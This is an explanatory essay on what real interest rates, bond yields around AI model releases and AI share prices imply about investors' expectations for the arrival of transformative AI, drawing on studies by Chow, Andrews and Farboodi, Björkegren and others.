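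A median of 60 years is also an extrapolation, because the price of a thirty-year bond bought in 2026 depends on what investors expect up to 2056. A rise of 1.15 points corresponds to a 29% chance that AI arrives by then, and the rest of the distribution comes from assuming a constant hazard rate. Investors who saw no chance before 2040 and a much higher chance afterwards could produce the same thirty-year yield.

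Shorter bonds are better evidence about short timelines. The ten-year TIPS yield was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Lange reports that it reached 2.95% by 3 December 2026. If AI caused the whole increase and its arrival means extinction, investors see about a 13% chance of it arriving within ten years. If its arrival means a boom, the figure is about 20%, because a dollar paid at maturity would still have much of its value if the boom began in the eighth or ninth year. Adjusting for late booms matters less over thirty years, where it shortens the median from 60 years to about 52.

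The thirty-year yield has risen since Halperin's interview. At the Treasury's auction on 20 August 2026, the thirty-year TIPS sold at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest for that maturity since October 2001 (Enna, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The market yield was 2.95% on 24 September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The rise in the yield from the end of 2022 to the August auction implies a hazard rate of 1.37% a year and a median about 50 years away. Attributing the entire yield to AI gives 23 years. The thirty-year yield has probably risen since September, because the ten-year yield climbed from 2.50% at a July auction to its December level. Each further tenth of a percentage point would shorten the 50 years by about three years.

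Yields often move by a tenth of a percentage point for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The day before the August auction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would double its buy-backs of long-term bonds, and Enna reports that thirty-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 percentage points. The formula, applied mechanically to that drop, would have moved the forecast date for transformative AI three years later.

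### The missing baseline

Calculating a date from the formula requires knowing *y0*, which no one has ever observed. The table shows what the August yield of 2.97% implies under several assumptions.

| Assumed yield without AI | Source of the assumption | Hazard rate | Chance within ten years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.44% | Low of November 2021 | 3.4% | 29% | 20 years |
| 0% | Entire yield attributed to AI | 3.0% | 26% | 23 years |
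| 1.14% | Average since 2010 | 1.8% | 17% | 38 years |
| 1.6% | End of 2022 | 1.4% | 13% | 50 years |
| 2.8% | Model with no transformative AI | 0.2% | 2% | 400 years |
| 4.40% | Peak of 1998–2001 | Negative | None | None |

The low and the average come from Multpl's *30 year real interest rate*, which uses Treasury data, and the peak comes from Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026).

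AI could account for more than the whole of today's yield if investors would accept a negative return in a world without AI. Investors have accepted negative returns before. In November 2021, they lent to the US government for thirty years on terms that guaranteed them a small loss after inflation, and that autumn the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Attributing the entire yield to AI therefore may not give the earliest date that the price allows.

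Using the late 1990s as the baseline gives the opposite result. The thirty-year real yield was 4.40% then, though this is a poor guide to what investors normally require, because the Treasury had only just begun to issue inflation-linked bonds and few traded. Still, the yield was that high before large language models existed, and against that baseline a yield of 2.97% shows no sign of AI.

Chow and colleagues knew that their model gets the level of interest rates wrong. With no chance of transformative AI, it gives 2.8%, when the actual rate at the time was 1.6%. They attribute the excess to the model's simplicity (it omits precautionary saving, for example) and treat the difference between its rates with and without AI as the informative result. This is a reasonable way to estimate how a given timeline would affect interest rates, but it is less useful for turning a yield into a date, because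 that requires the correct level. The end of 2022, just before the post appeared, is a convenient baseline, but we don't know what traders expected of AI then any more than we know what they expect now.

However, none of the baselines in the table leads to a short timeline. In the model, a ten-year median adds 6.5 points to the thirty-year rate. Investors who held that view at a yield of 2.97% would have to be willing to lend at about −3.5% if AI were impossible, a point below even the British bond. A five-year median would require about −10%. If the model is roughly right about what money will be worth after transformative AI arrives, yields are strong evidence that investors don't expect it within ten years, but very weak evidence for choosing between 2050 and 2090.

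### Whether real rates predict growth

This reasoning assumes that people lend less when they expect to be richer. The simplest evidence that they do comes from the inflation-linked bonds of four countries: the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Australia since 1995 and Canada since 1991. Chow and colleagues plotted the real rate at the end of each year against economic growth over the next ten years. For the United States and Britain, they also used growth over the next fifteen and twenty years. In each case, higher rates came before faster growth.

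They also fitted a line to the ten-year data, but warned that using it for prediction takes it "far too seriously". On that line, the American rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponded to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and Britain's rate of −0.2% to growth of 0.7%. Extending the line through those two points to the American rate of 2.95% in December 2026 gives growth of about 4% a year. That would match the best years of the late 1990s and is well above current American growth, but far below 30%.

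The plots contain much less evidence than their number of points suggests. The decades starting in 2000 and 2001 share nine years, so the American data up to 2022 contain only about two separate decades. Growth in the four countries also tends to rise and fall together, which further reduces the number of independent cases. Interest rates and growth both changed slowly over the period, while populations aged, retirements lengthened and capital moved more freely between countries. Any of these trends could have lowered rates without lowering people's expectations of growth. Chow and colleagues list most of these problems, but argue that a change as large as transformative AI would outweigh the other influences. That is plausible, but it doesn't help establish the relationship in data from ordinary times.

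Chow and colleagues also used surveys covering 89 countries from Consensus Economics, which regularly asks professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years. The surveys let them compare interest rates with the growth that people expected at the time instead of the growth that followed. They could also use ordinary bonds, by subtracting the inflation that forecasters expected from the bonds' yields.

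Across countries with inflation-linked bonds, real interest rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth. In the larger sample of ordinary bonds, they were only about 0.2 points higher, and differences in expected growth accounted for about 1% of the variation in rates. Chow and colleagues put more trust in comparisons of changes over time within countries, because errors in measuring the level of rates then partly cancel out. In these comparisons, each extra point of expected growth was associated with an average rise of about 0.5 points in real rates. The relationship was positive in every version and usually statistically significant, but expected growth never accounted for more than 10% of the variation. They acknowledge that the Ramsey rule is "unlikely to be the full story".

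The half-point figure is an estimate of *σ*, and it is half the value their model uses. A lower *σ* means a dollar keeps more of its value in a boom, so the same yield is compatible with a higher chance of a boom. If *σ* is 0.5 and AI's arrival always means growth of 30%, a rise of 1.15 points in the thirty-year yield implies a median arrival date about 43 years away instead of 52. Other methods give very different values of *σ*. Chow and colleagues cite a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a *σ* of 10. At that value, even a modest change in expected growth should move rates enormously.

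The surveys include no event like the one being forecast. To limit the effect of errors, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though they report that the results mostly hold without this step. Applying their estimates to a jump of 28 percentage points means assuming that a pattern found among small changes also holds for much larger ones.

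A correlation between interest rates and expected growth also doesn't prove that expectations move rates. Chow and colleagues planned to address this in the 2023 paper by treating announcements of new patents as news about growth, but the section on patents contains only the words "In progress". They state in the abstract of the December 2024 version, retitled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, that higher long-term growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates, and note that other recent studies found otherwise.

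There is no comparable test for extinction, because no one has a record of how the risk has varied. The best evidence is about individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less. The effect of extinction risk could be larger, because people who expect only their own early death may still save for their children, and extinction would remove that reason too. It could also be smaller, because people may find it harder to act on an abstract risk to everyone than on a diagnosis. Surveys from the Cold War might have settled this, but the post and the paper, though by the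 same authors, report them differently. The post describes studies in which people who feared nuclear war saved less, while the paper says that most of the studies found they saved more.

### Other ways for AI to move rates

Interest rates depend on the demand for loans as well as the supply of savings, and AI companies are borrowing heavily. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin mentioned a bond of about $27 billion that Meta had issued to pay for data centres, and said that such borrowing is probably already pushing rates up. A company will borrow at 6% to build a data centre that it expects to earn 10%, whether or not it expects 30% economic growth. An observer who counts the resulting rise in rates as part of the hazard rate will infer too early a date. Demand for capital is also an alternative explanation for the historical pattern, because an investment boom can raise both interest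 rates and later growth without anyone saving less.

Competition between savers could have a similar effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that try to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives because wealth will give them an advantage afterwards. They accept a lower return on productive capital in exchange for that advantage, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. If this happens in practice, a given yield implies a lower chance of transformative AI than the simple formula suggests.

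Other considerations point the opposite way. In the Ramsey rule, consumption growth (*g*) matters only because it makes a further dollar less valuable. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, a further dollar could stay valuable however rich they become. The same is true if people care mainly about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, since a boom that lifts everyone equally leaves them no better off. Chow and colleagues accept that in either case the prospect of a boom would leave rates unchanged, although the prospect of extinction would still raise them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that economic growth takes different forms, so a theory that links rates to growth in general may fail for the particular kind that AI brings. In some models, AI lowers rates. The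 economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025) also cite work on how widespread adoption could slow growth, which would lower rates under the Ramsey rule itself.

In 2026, Halperin defended the interest-rate argument as "a simple gut check" on forecasts of growth above 10%, not as a way to date AI's arrival. In the model, growth of 5% is much harder to detect. If growth rose to 5% immediately and stayed there for thirty years, Americans would be more than two and a half times as rich in 2056 as they would otherwise be. Yet if investors saw a 30% chance of this, it would add only about 0.7 points to the thirty-year rate, with *σ* at 1. Long-term rates have risen by much more than that, 3 or 4 points, since the depths of the pandemic. Halperin thinks that monetary policy and the fight against inflation are probably responsible.

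## What bond yields have done, and the rival explanations

The missing baseline matters less for changes in yields than for their level. If investors learn something about AI at a known time, an observer can compare yields before and after without knowing what they would be if AI didn't exist. Under the simple model, news that transformative AI is closer than expected should make people less willing to lend, and yields should rise. But yields fell around the main AI releases from late 2022 to the end of 2025.

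### Yields around model releases

The evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026), which examines the dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major new models. Andrews and Farboodi chose these companies because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between pairs of models. The sample has 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025, and runs from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 11 December 2025.

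For each date, they followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before the release to 30 trading days after it. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower until the end of the window. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outsiders often see a model early. METR, for example, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

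Because the releases came so close together, many days fall within several windows. A Tuesday might be three days before one release and ten days after another. Andrews and Farboodi estimated an average effect for each day of the window and treated that Tuesday's change in yields as the sum of two such effects. This assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up, which they acknowledge is imperfect.

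They also classified each release as good or bad news about AI progress, counting it as good if the median Metaculus forecast date for the first general AI system moved earlier over the 15 trading days on either side of the release. By this measure, 17 releases were good news and 13 were bad. Yields fell clearly around the good-news releases and showed no significant change around the others.

### Whether the falls are a coincidence

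Thirty dates make a small sample, and many other events moved bond prices in those three years. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4. To see how easily chance could produce falls of this size, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 placebo samples of random trading days, each with the same number of days per calendar year as the real sample, and measured the change in yields around those days. The p-value is roughly the share of placebo samples with a change at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

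This test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is as good as random, which would be false if companies rush out models in response to one another. Another test therefore keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows releases to cluster, but it assumes that yields behaved similarly throughout and can't use releases after early July 2025.

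Andrews and Farboodi looked at many maturities, so a few would probably show a large change by chance. They correct their p-values for this by comparing the largest change at any maturity in the real data with the largest in each placebo sample.

| Releases | Random dates, 15-day window | Random dates, 30-day window | Shifted yields, 15-day window | Shifted yields, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
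| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If releases were unrelated to yields, random dates would produce changes as large as those around all 30 releases about 4% of the time in the 15-day window and 13% of the time in the 30-day window. The usual threshold in economics is 5%. The longer window includes more unrelated news, which makes a real effect harder to detect. However, a reader with no prior reason to prefer the shorter window should double the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 for all releases and 0.014 for those with good news. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the 17 releases with good news but borderline for the full sample.

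Finding a significant effect in one group and none in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi tested the link more directly by ranking the releases twice, once by how far the Metaculus date moved and once by how far yields moved. In the 15-day window, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.61 for the ten-year TIPS yield, so yields tended to fall most when forecasters moved their dates forward the most. The corrected p-value across all maturities was 0.003. In the 30-day window, the correlation was only 0.22 and the corrected p-value was 0.441. The evidence that yields fell around good news about AI is therefore good, but the evidence that the size of the news mattered beyond three weeks is much weaker.

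Yields didn't rise around the bad news, though we would expect them to if they respond to the pace of progress. One reason may be that the bad news was mild. On another Metaculus question, the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good releases, but it also rose by 0.5 points around the other 13. Most of these changes came in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters already put the chance above 95% by late 2023.

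The falls in yields don't depend on any single release, although dropping certain groups of two or three dates makes them statistically insignificant. At long maturities, the falls remain after controlling for stock-market volatility, the tone of the news and surprises in economic data.

The bond manager PIMCO found a similar pattern in the real interest rate on a five-year loan that starts five years from now (*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*). From January 2023, this rate rose by about one percentage point overall, but its changes on the 43 days with a major model release added up to a fall of about one point. Its changes on all other days must therefore have added up to a rise of about two points. PIMCO's result supports Andrews and Farboodi's finding less than it first appears to, because they found that yields began falling well before the release day.

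The thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to an average of 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed. A reader could conclude from this rise alone that investors were gradually pricing in transformative AI, or conclude the opposite by looking only at the days around AI model releases.

### Open and closed models

Most of the models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample are closed, meaning that the company doesn't release the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Anyone can download and run an open model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Over the 15-day window, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the median open release. The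 net effect of all 47 releases was roughly zero.

This is hard to explain if yields respond only to how soon powerful AI will arrive. Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release. Open models are usually less capable, but Björkegren found that the response of yields did not differ meaningfully with a model's performance or its distance from the best model available. Among open models, the response also didn't depend on whether the developer was Chinese.

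Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, a difference central to Andrews and Farboodi's paper. The two studies use different releases and somewhat different methods, so one of the patterns may disappear with more data. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less significant.

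If the contrast between open and closed models is real, investors may care about who profits from AI as well as how capable it is. The owners of a closed model can charge for it, while an open model spreads the gains more widely and may encourage many ordinary companies to borrow and invest in using it. Several of the explanations for falling yields depend on who gains.

### Lower growth or less fear

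The simple model can explain the falls in yields only if investors drew surprising conclusions from the releases. Either they came to expect slower consumption growth, or they came to think it less likely that extinction or unlimited abundance would make money worthless.

Andrews and Farboodi calculated how far beliefs would have to move to explain the change in yields. With *σ* at 2, the average release would have to lower either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of extinction or abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these declines would total 1.47 and 2.93 points, respectively.

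The second total is implausible. Even if all of the thirty-year real yield at the end of 2022 were attributed to AI, the hazard rate would be only 1.6% a year. The releases could not have removed 2.93 points unless investors kept raising their estimates between releases or would have accepted a negative yield without AI. The first total would erase most of the 1.8% annual growth that Chow and colleagues assume in a world without transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi also find these magnitudes surprisingly large and consider some of the model's assumptions implausible.

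They have another reason to doubt that changing fears of extinction explain everything. An ordinary Treasury and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would both become worthless if humanity died out, so a shift in that risk should change both prices by the same proportion. But around releases, ordinary Treasuries with maturities of nine years or more gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. The difference is only marginally significant, but it suggests that investors also changed their minds about something else, perhaps long-run inflation.

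Investors could still lower their growth expectations after good news about AI if they think it will replace workers without increasing output much. A release could also reassure investors who had feared something worse. But it would be strange for investors to be so consistently disappointed or reassured by the same releases that led forecasters to expect AI sooner.

### A boom that bondholders miss

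The simple model treats the economy as one household that owns all the shares and bonds and receives all the wages. Caleb Maresca's 2026 paper drops this assumption. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year in the main version of the model but lowers the safe interest rate to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

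Andrews and Farboodi argue that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may own few risky assets and depend on wages that AI makes less valuable. They expect to be poorer, so they are eager to save even as the economy booms.

The Ramsey rule illustrates this if *g* is the consumption growth of the people who buy bonds. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, the real rate is about 12% if everyone's consumption grows by 11% a year. If bond buyers expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the rate is zero, however fast the economy grows.

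This explanation works only if something stops shareholders from borrowing at interest rates close to zero to buy more shares, which would push the safe rate back up. Either shares must be very risky or lenders must limit how much people can borrow. It is also unclear how much ordinary workers affect the price of US government bonds, since wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices and own most of the shares.

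Maresca's 2025 model predicts the opposite effect on interest rates. In the model, AI takes over all human labour, and households receive the resulting income in proportion to the capital they own when it arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, but because they all do so, none ends up with a larger share. Maresca found that this competition would raise one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it.

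In both models, AI automates most labour and enriches the owners of capital. They differ mainly in who lends. In the 2025 model, every household can own capital, and the only uncertainty is when AI will arrive. Anyone who buys a bond instead of capital gives up a claim on AI's future income, so they demand a high interest rate. In the 2026 model, households differ in what they own and in the risks they face, and a bond protects people who won't share in the gains. Growth is also slower in the 2026 model, at 11%, whereas productivity alone grows at 30% in the 2025 model. But slower growth by itself would only make the rise in interest rates smaller, not turn it into a fall.

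### Savings, caution and public debt

Interest rates could also fall if AI makes the rich richer and they save most of the gains. Andrews and Farboodi describe a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which households save a larger share of their income as their wealth grows. An AI boom raises share prices, the gains go mostly to wealthy households, and their extra savings push interest rates down. Low rates support high share prices and more investment in AI. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to expect to be poorer.

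US evidence suggests that rising share prices push interest rates up, at least for now. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed estimates that Americans spend about three cents more each year for every extra dollar of stock wealth. Given how far share prices have risen since the launch of ChatGPT, that would add between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to annual consumption. Caballero could reply that the other 97 cents stay invested. The effect on rates would then depend on whether shareholders want to hold more bonds as they grow richer or are content to keep their shares.

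PIMCO favours a different explanation, that people save more because they fear losing their jobs to AI. But the US personal saving rate has generally fallen since ChatGPT appeared and is near a historic low, as Horwich notes. Andrews and Farboodi also found that changes in uncertainty seem to have mattered little around releases. However, their test measures uncertainty about total consumption, and people can be confident about the economy while worrying about their own jobs.

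Better public finances are another possible explanation. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would raise US tax revenue much more than it would raise spending, so good news about AI makes government debt safer. An extra half a percentage point of growth each year would make the economy about 10% larger after twenty years, and the tax base would grow by roughly as much. Investors who expect this will accept a lower yield even if they also expect to be richer.

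If this were the main cause, insurance against a US default should become cheaper around good news. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of five-year credit default swaps, which pay out if the government defaults, changed little, although five-year bond yields fell. These swaps don't cover the risk that the government will let inflation erode its debts, which is arguably more likely than default when a government borrows in its own currency. But yields also fell on inflation-linked bonds, which protect their holders against that risk.

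Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around good news, and not by noticeably less than Treasury yields. That suggests a broader change than an improvement in the government's finances, unless AI made companies safer by about the same amount. But PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from the term premium, the extra return investors want for committing money for a long time. A safer government would reduce that premium, but so would greater demand for safe assets for any other reason.

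### The rise in yields during 2026

In 2026, yields rose by far more than they had fallen around the typical release. The twenty-year Treasury yield averaged 4.61% in October 2025 and was 5.51% a year later, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. The ten-year yield was 5.06% in early December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026), which used FRED data. The ten-year yield's highest point in the five years to May 2026 had been 4.98%, in October 2023, according to The FRED Blog.

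Comparing the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries roughly separates the rise in real yields from the change in the inflation investors expect. Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025) gives both yields for 20 November 2025. For May 2026, the table uses the ordinary yield from U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026) and the month's average real yield from ALFRED, FRED's archive of past data. The last row combines the 5.06% with the real yield Lange reported.

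| Date | Ten-year yield | Ten-year real yield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 4.00% | 1.84% | 2.16 points |
| May 2026 | 4.47% | 2.04% | 2.43 points |
| Early December 2026 | 5.06% | 2.95% | 2.11 points |

Until May, more than half of the rise came from expected inflation. After that, expected inflation fell back and real yields rose by about 0.9 percentage points. Monthly averages in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* climbed steadily from 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October. Over the whole period, the real yield accounts for all of the increase.

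The starting point is slightly uncertain, because Tipswatch thought the gap in November 2025 might be unusually low. Using the 4.074% yield from the official auction eight days earlier (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Auction Results*, 2025) would make the gap 2.23 points, which would strengthen the conclusion that expected inflation over the decade didn't rise.

Inflation may still have raised real yields, because investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight it by raising interest rates. On 2 December, oil cost $95.75 a barrel and traders expected at least three rate rises by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026). Three quarter-point rises that lasted three years would add only about 0.2 points to the average rate over ten years. Investors may also have given up on rate cuts they had expected a year earlier, but an increase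 of 1.1 points would need a much larger or longer-lasting change in the Fed's plans.

Data centres are an obvious candidate for the rest. Horwich reports that the five largest investors in AI data centres spent $200 billion in 2024 and are projected to spend close to $1 trillion a year by 2027. Total US private investment is about $5.5 trillion. However, McKay points out that private investment as a share of GDP has been roughly flat since 2018, because investment in housing has shrunk as investment in data centres has grown. McKay concludes that AI hasn't yet had much effect on total investment.

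That doesn't rule out data centres as a cause of higher rates. If the supply of savings is nearly fixed, AI companies can borrow more only by outbidding other borrowers, which pushes up interest rates. Housing investment would shrink, total investment would stay flat and yields would rise. The same pattern would appear if the Fed had raised rates to fight inflation, which depressed housing, while AI companies kept building. McKay's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and it dates from August, before about half of the year's rise in real yields.

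Expectations of faster growth are a weaker explanation. McKay doubts that many people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. Horwich found no sign of a productivity boom in the data through early 2026, and one of the more refined measures had been declining since 2024. Still, households that spend more because their AI shares have risen behave much as the simple model predicts, since they are consuming some of AI's future profits in advance. Their spending raises interest rates even if they never think about economic growth.

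Expected productivity gains have also become an argument for lower rates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Stephen Miran of the Federal Reserve Board and Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to lead the Fed, argued that AI would lower production costs and inflation, so the Fed could cut rates immediately. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*, accepts that AI could reduce costs but rejects the conclusion. If investors expected the Fed to accept Bessent's argument, good news about productivity could lower yields through the Fed's decisions alone.

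Government borrowing could have raised real yields without raising expected inflation, which fits the figures for the second half of the year. The brief fall in yields after August's buy-back announcement suggests that the amount of debt investors have to hold affects yields, but it doesn't show how much of the year's increase came from debt.

The rise in real yields was concentrated in the first ten years, which is another clue to its cause. Between late 2025 and September 2026, the ten-year real yield rose by about 0.8 points, from 1.84% to 2.64%, while the thirty-year real yield rose by about 0.4 points, from 2.58% to 2.95%. A thirty-year loan is equivalent to a ten-year loan followed by a twenty-year one, so these yields imply that the rate for the last twenty years rose by only about 0.15 points, from 2.95% to 3.10%.

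Almost all of the change therefore concerned the next ten years. An investment boom or a campaign against inflation would produce this pattern, since both eventually end, but so would a shorter AI timeline. In the simple model, yields would have risen in the same way if investors had added about 8% to the chance of transformative AI arriving within a decade and left their expectations for later years unchanged.

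If enthusiasm for AI was holding yields up, a sell-off in AI shares should have lowered them, and market movements in late November give a rough test of this. In the week before 22 November, the ten-year yield instead rose by 0.29 percentage points, its largest weekly increase since April 2025, according to a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Holds Above 5% for 27 Days* (2026). The same page showed the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 down 4.6% at the latest close. Two days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.92%* (2026) showed a lower yield and a recovery in shares.

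These movements count against the idea that optimism about AI was driving yields up from day to day, and they match the direction that Andrews and Farboodi found around releases. But causation could run the other way, because higher yields make distant profits less valuable and so lower the price of technology shares. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since it covers only a few days, and it is little guide to how borrowing for data centres might steadily push yields up over a year.

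### What a forecaster can infer

A belief that AI will automate most work within ten years could raise yields by making people feel richer or compete to own capital. It could also lower them by making bondholders poorer and the government a safer borrower. Borrowing for data centres adds upward pressure either way. Forecasters therefore can't treat the 2026 rise in yields as a sign that investors increasingly expect a short timeline, and sceptics can't treat the falls around AI releases as a sign that investors are unimpressed. If anything, the falls suggest that investors pay attention to AI, because releases that gave them no information about the future shouldn't move long-term bonds.

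The level of yields also becomes weaker evidence about what investors believe. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that investors expect transformative AI within ten years. Under the simple model, suppose today's yields would be ten times as likely if investors don't expect it. An observer who is certain of that model should lower the 50% to about 9%. One who gives equal weight to the simple model and to a model in which the expectation doesn't affect yields should lower it only to about 35%. The factor of ten is invented, but some doubt about the model has a large effect for any such number.

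How much doubt is reasonable depends on the future a forecaster expects. The models in which AI lowers interest rates all assume that someone is alive to collect on the bond, and most also assume an unequal boom, so they don't explain why people who expect extinction would lend at low rates. Fear of a lesser catastrophe would lower yields, because a bond that still pays when most people have become poor is especially valuable. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2035 therefore disagrees with bond investors much more clearly than someone who expects a boom whose profits go mainly to shareholders, unless the extinction would be too sudden for anyone to trade on beforehand.

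## What share prices say about AI's arrival

Bond yields are within their historical range, but investors pay very high prices for shares in companies that make AI chips or run AI models. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) noted that Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion and inferred that investors expect enormous profits from AI. These share prices don't show that shareholders agree with forecasters who have short timelines, because a company can make enormous profits without transforming the economy, and a share's price depends on more than profits.

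### What goes into a share price

If a company will pay a dividend *D* next year, investors expect the dividend to grow at a rate *g* forever, and they require a return *r*, the share is worth *D*/(*r* − *g*). The required return is the real interest rate plus a premium for risk.

AI complicates this in two ways. Owners could lose everything if humanity dies out or a government takes over the company. If the yearly chance of this is *h*, the price falls to *D*/(*r* + *h* − *g*). Shares in AI companies might also pay best when AI has made their owners worse off in other ways. They would then work partly as insurance (a hedge), so people would accept a lower *r*.

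| Assumptions | Price as a multiple of next year's dividend |
|---|---|
| Required return of 8%, growth of 5% | 33 |
| Growth one point higher | 50 |
| Growth and required return both one point higher | 33 |
| Growth one point higher, plus a 1% yearly chance of losing everything | 33 |
| Original growth, but investors accept one point less because the share is a hedge | 50 |

If the price rises from 33 to 50 times dividends, investors may expect faster growth or want insurance, and the rise doesn't show which. Even if the price doesn't change, investors may expect both a boom and a serious risk of extinction.

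Buyers may also pay more than any of this justifies because they expect to resell at a higher price. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They find that valuations are best supported at large public suppliers such as Nvidia, and least supported at private model developers, speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits.

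### The case against using shares

Chow and colleagues consider it "simply futile" to extract AI timelines from share prices. The prospect of AI going well and the prospect of extinction both push yields up, but they push share prices in opposite directions, because extinction would make shares worthless. Even if AI goes well, a government might nationalise the company that built it, or the company might have promised to give away its profits above some limit. The company that succeeds might also be privately held.

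Chow and colleagues' remaining objection is that fast growth raises the rate at which investors discount future profits. Under the Ramsey rule, an extra point of growth adds *σ* points to the interest rate. If dividends grow with the economy, faster growth therefore lowers share prices when *σ* is above 1 and raises them when it is below 1. Chow and colleagues state this condition backwards. Their survey estimate of *σ*, about 0.5, implies that faster growth raises share prices, but they also cite the economist John Cochrane's argument that in practice faster growth lowers them.

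The market's reaction to OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026 shows how much share prices depend on who gets the profits from AI. On the first trading day after Jensen Huang said Astra had achieved AGI, Nvidia fell 2% while the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the shares that rose were those of the companies most dependent on OpenAI, which had regained the lead from its rivals. Investors can evidently get some exposure to a private laboratory by buying shares in its public partners. But the reaction concerned which company was ahead, and Halperin points out that competition could make AI companies resemble Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google.

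Some readers of Chow and colleagues replied that AI shares should be compared with other shares. A higher interest rate lowers the price of both, so much of the discounting problem cancels out. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured how strongly each company's shares moved with AI as of September 2025. Companies one standard deviation higher on this measure spent about 9.6% more on capital investment over the next three quarters than companies that had spent the same amount the year before. Relative prices therefore contained some information about which companies would invest heavily, but this finding is weak evidence of when AI will transform the economy.

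Share prices also lack a baseline, as bond yields do. One reader of Chow and colleagues observed that we can't tell how much of Nvidia's price depends on an AI boom, because we can't see what the company would be worth without one.

The share prices of companies outside AI are a useful clue to what investors expect. *What's the current stock market bubble?* notes that Walmart trades at more than 40 times its yearly earnings, although its sales have grown by only 1–6% a year for 15 years. Most of the value of such a share comes from distant profits, which would be worth little today if investors expected real interest rates to rise sharply. Walmart's price therefore suggests that its shareholders expect a fairly normal economy, unless they have overpaid for other reasons.

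### Shulman's reply

The researcher Carl Shulman defended AI shares in the debate that followed the 2023 post. A common argument for ignoring the market is that a bet on transformative AI pays off too late. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* says such a bet "ties up your capital until it loses its value", because the winner will be dead or too rich to need the money.

Shulman answers that AI companies' sales can grow for years before any transformation. As sales grow, other investors raise their forecasts and share prices rise, so an early buyer can sell while money is still useful. Shulman considers this a much more profitable and capital-efficient bet than one on interest rates, and expects belief in short timelines to affect AI share prices first.

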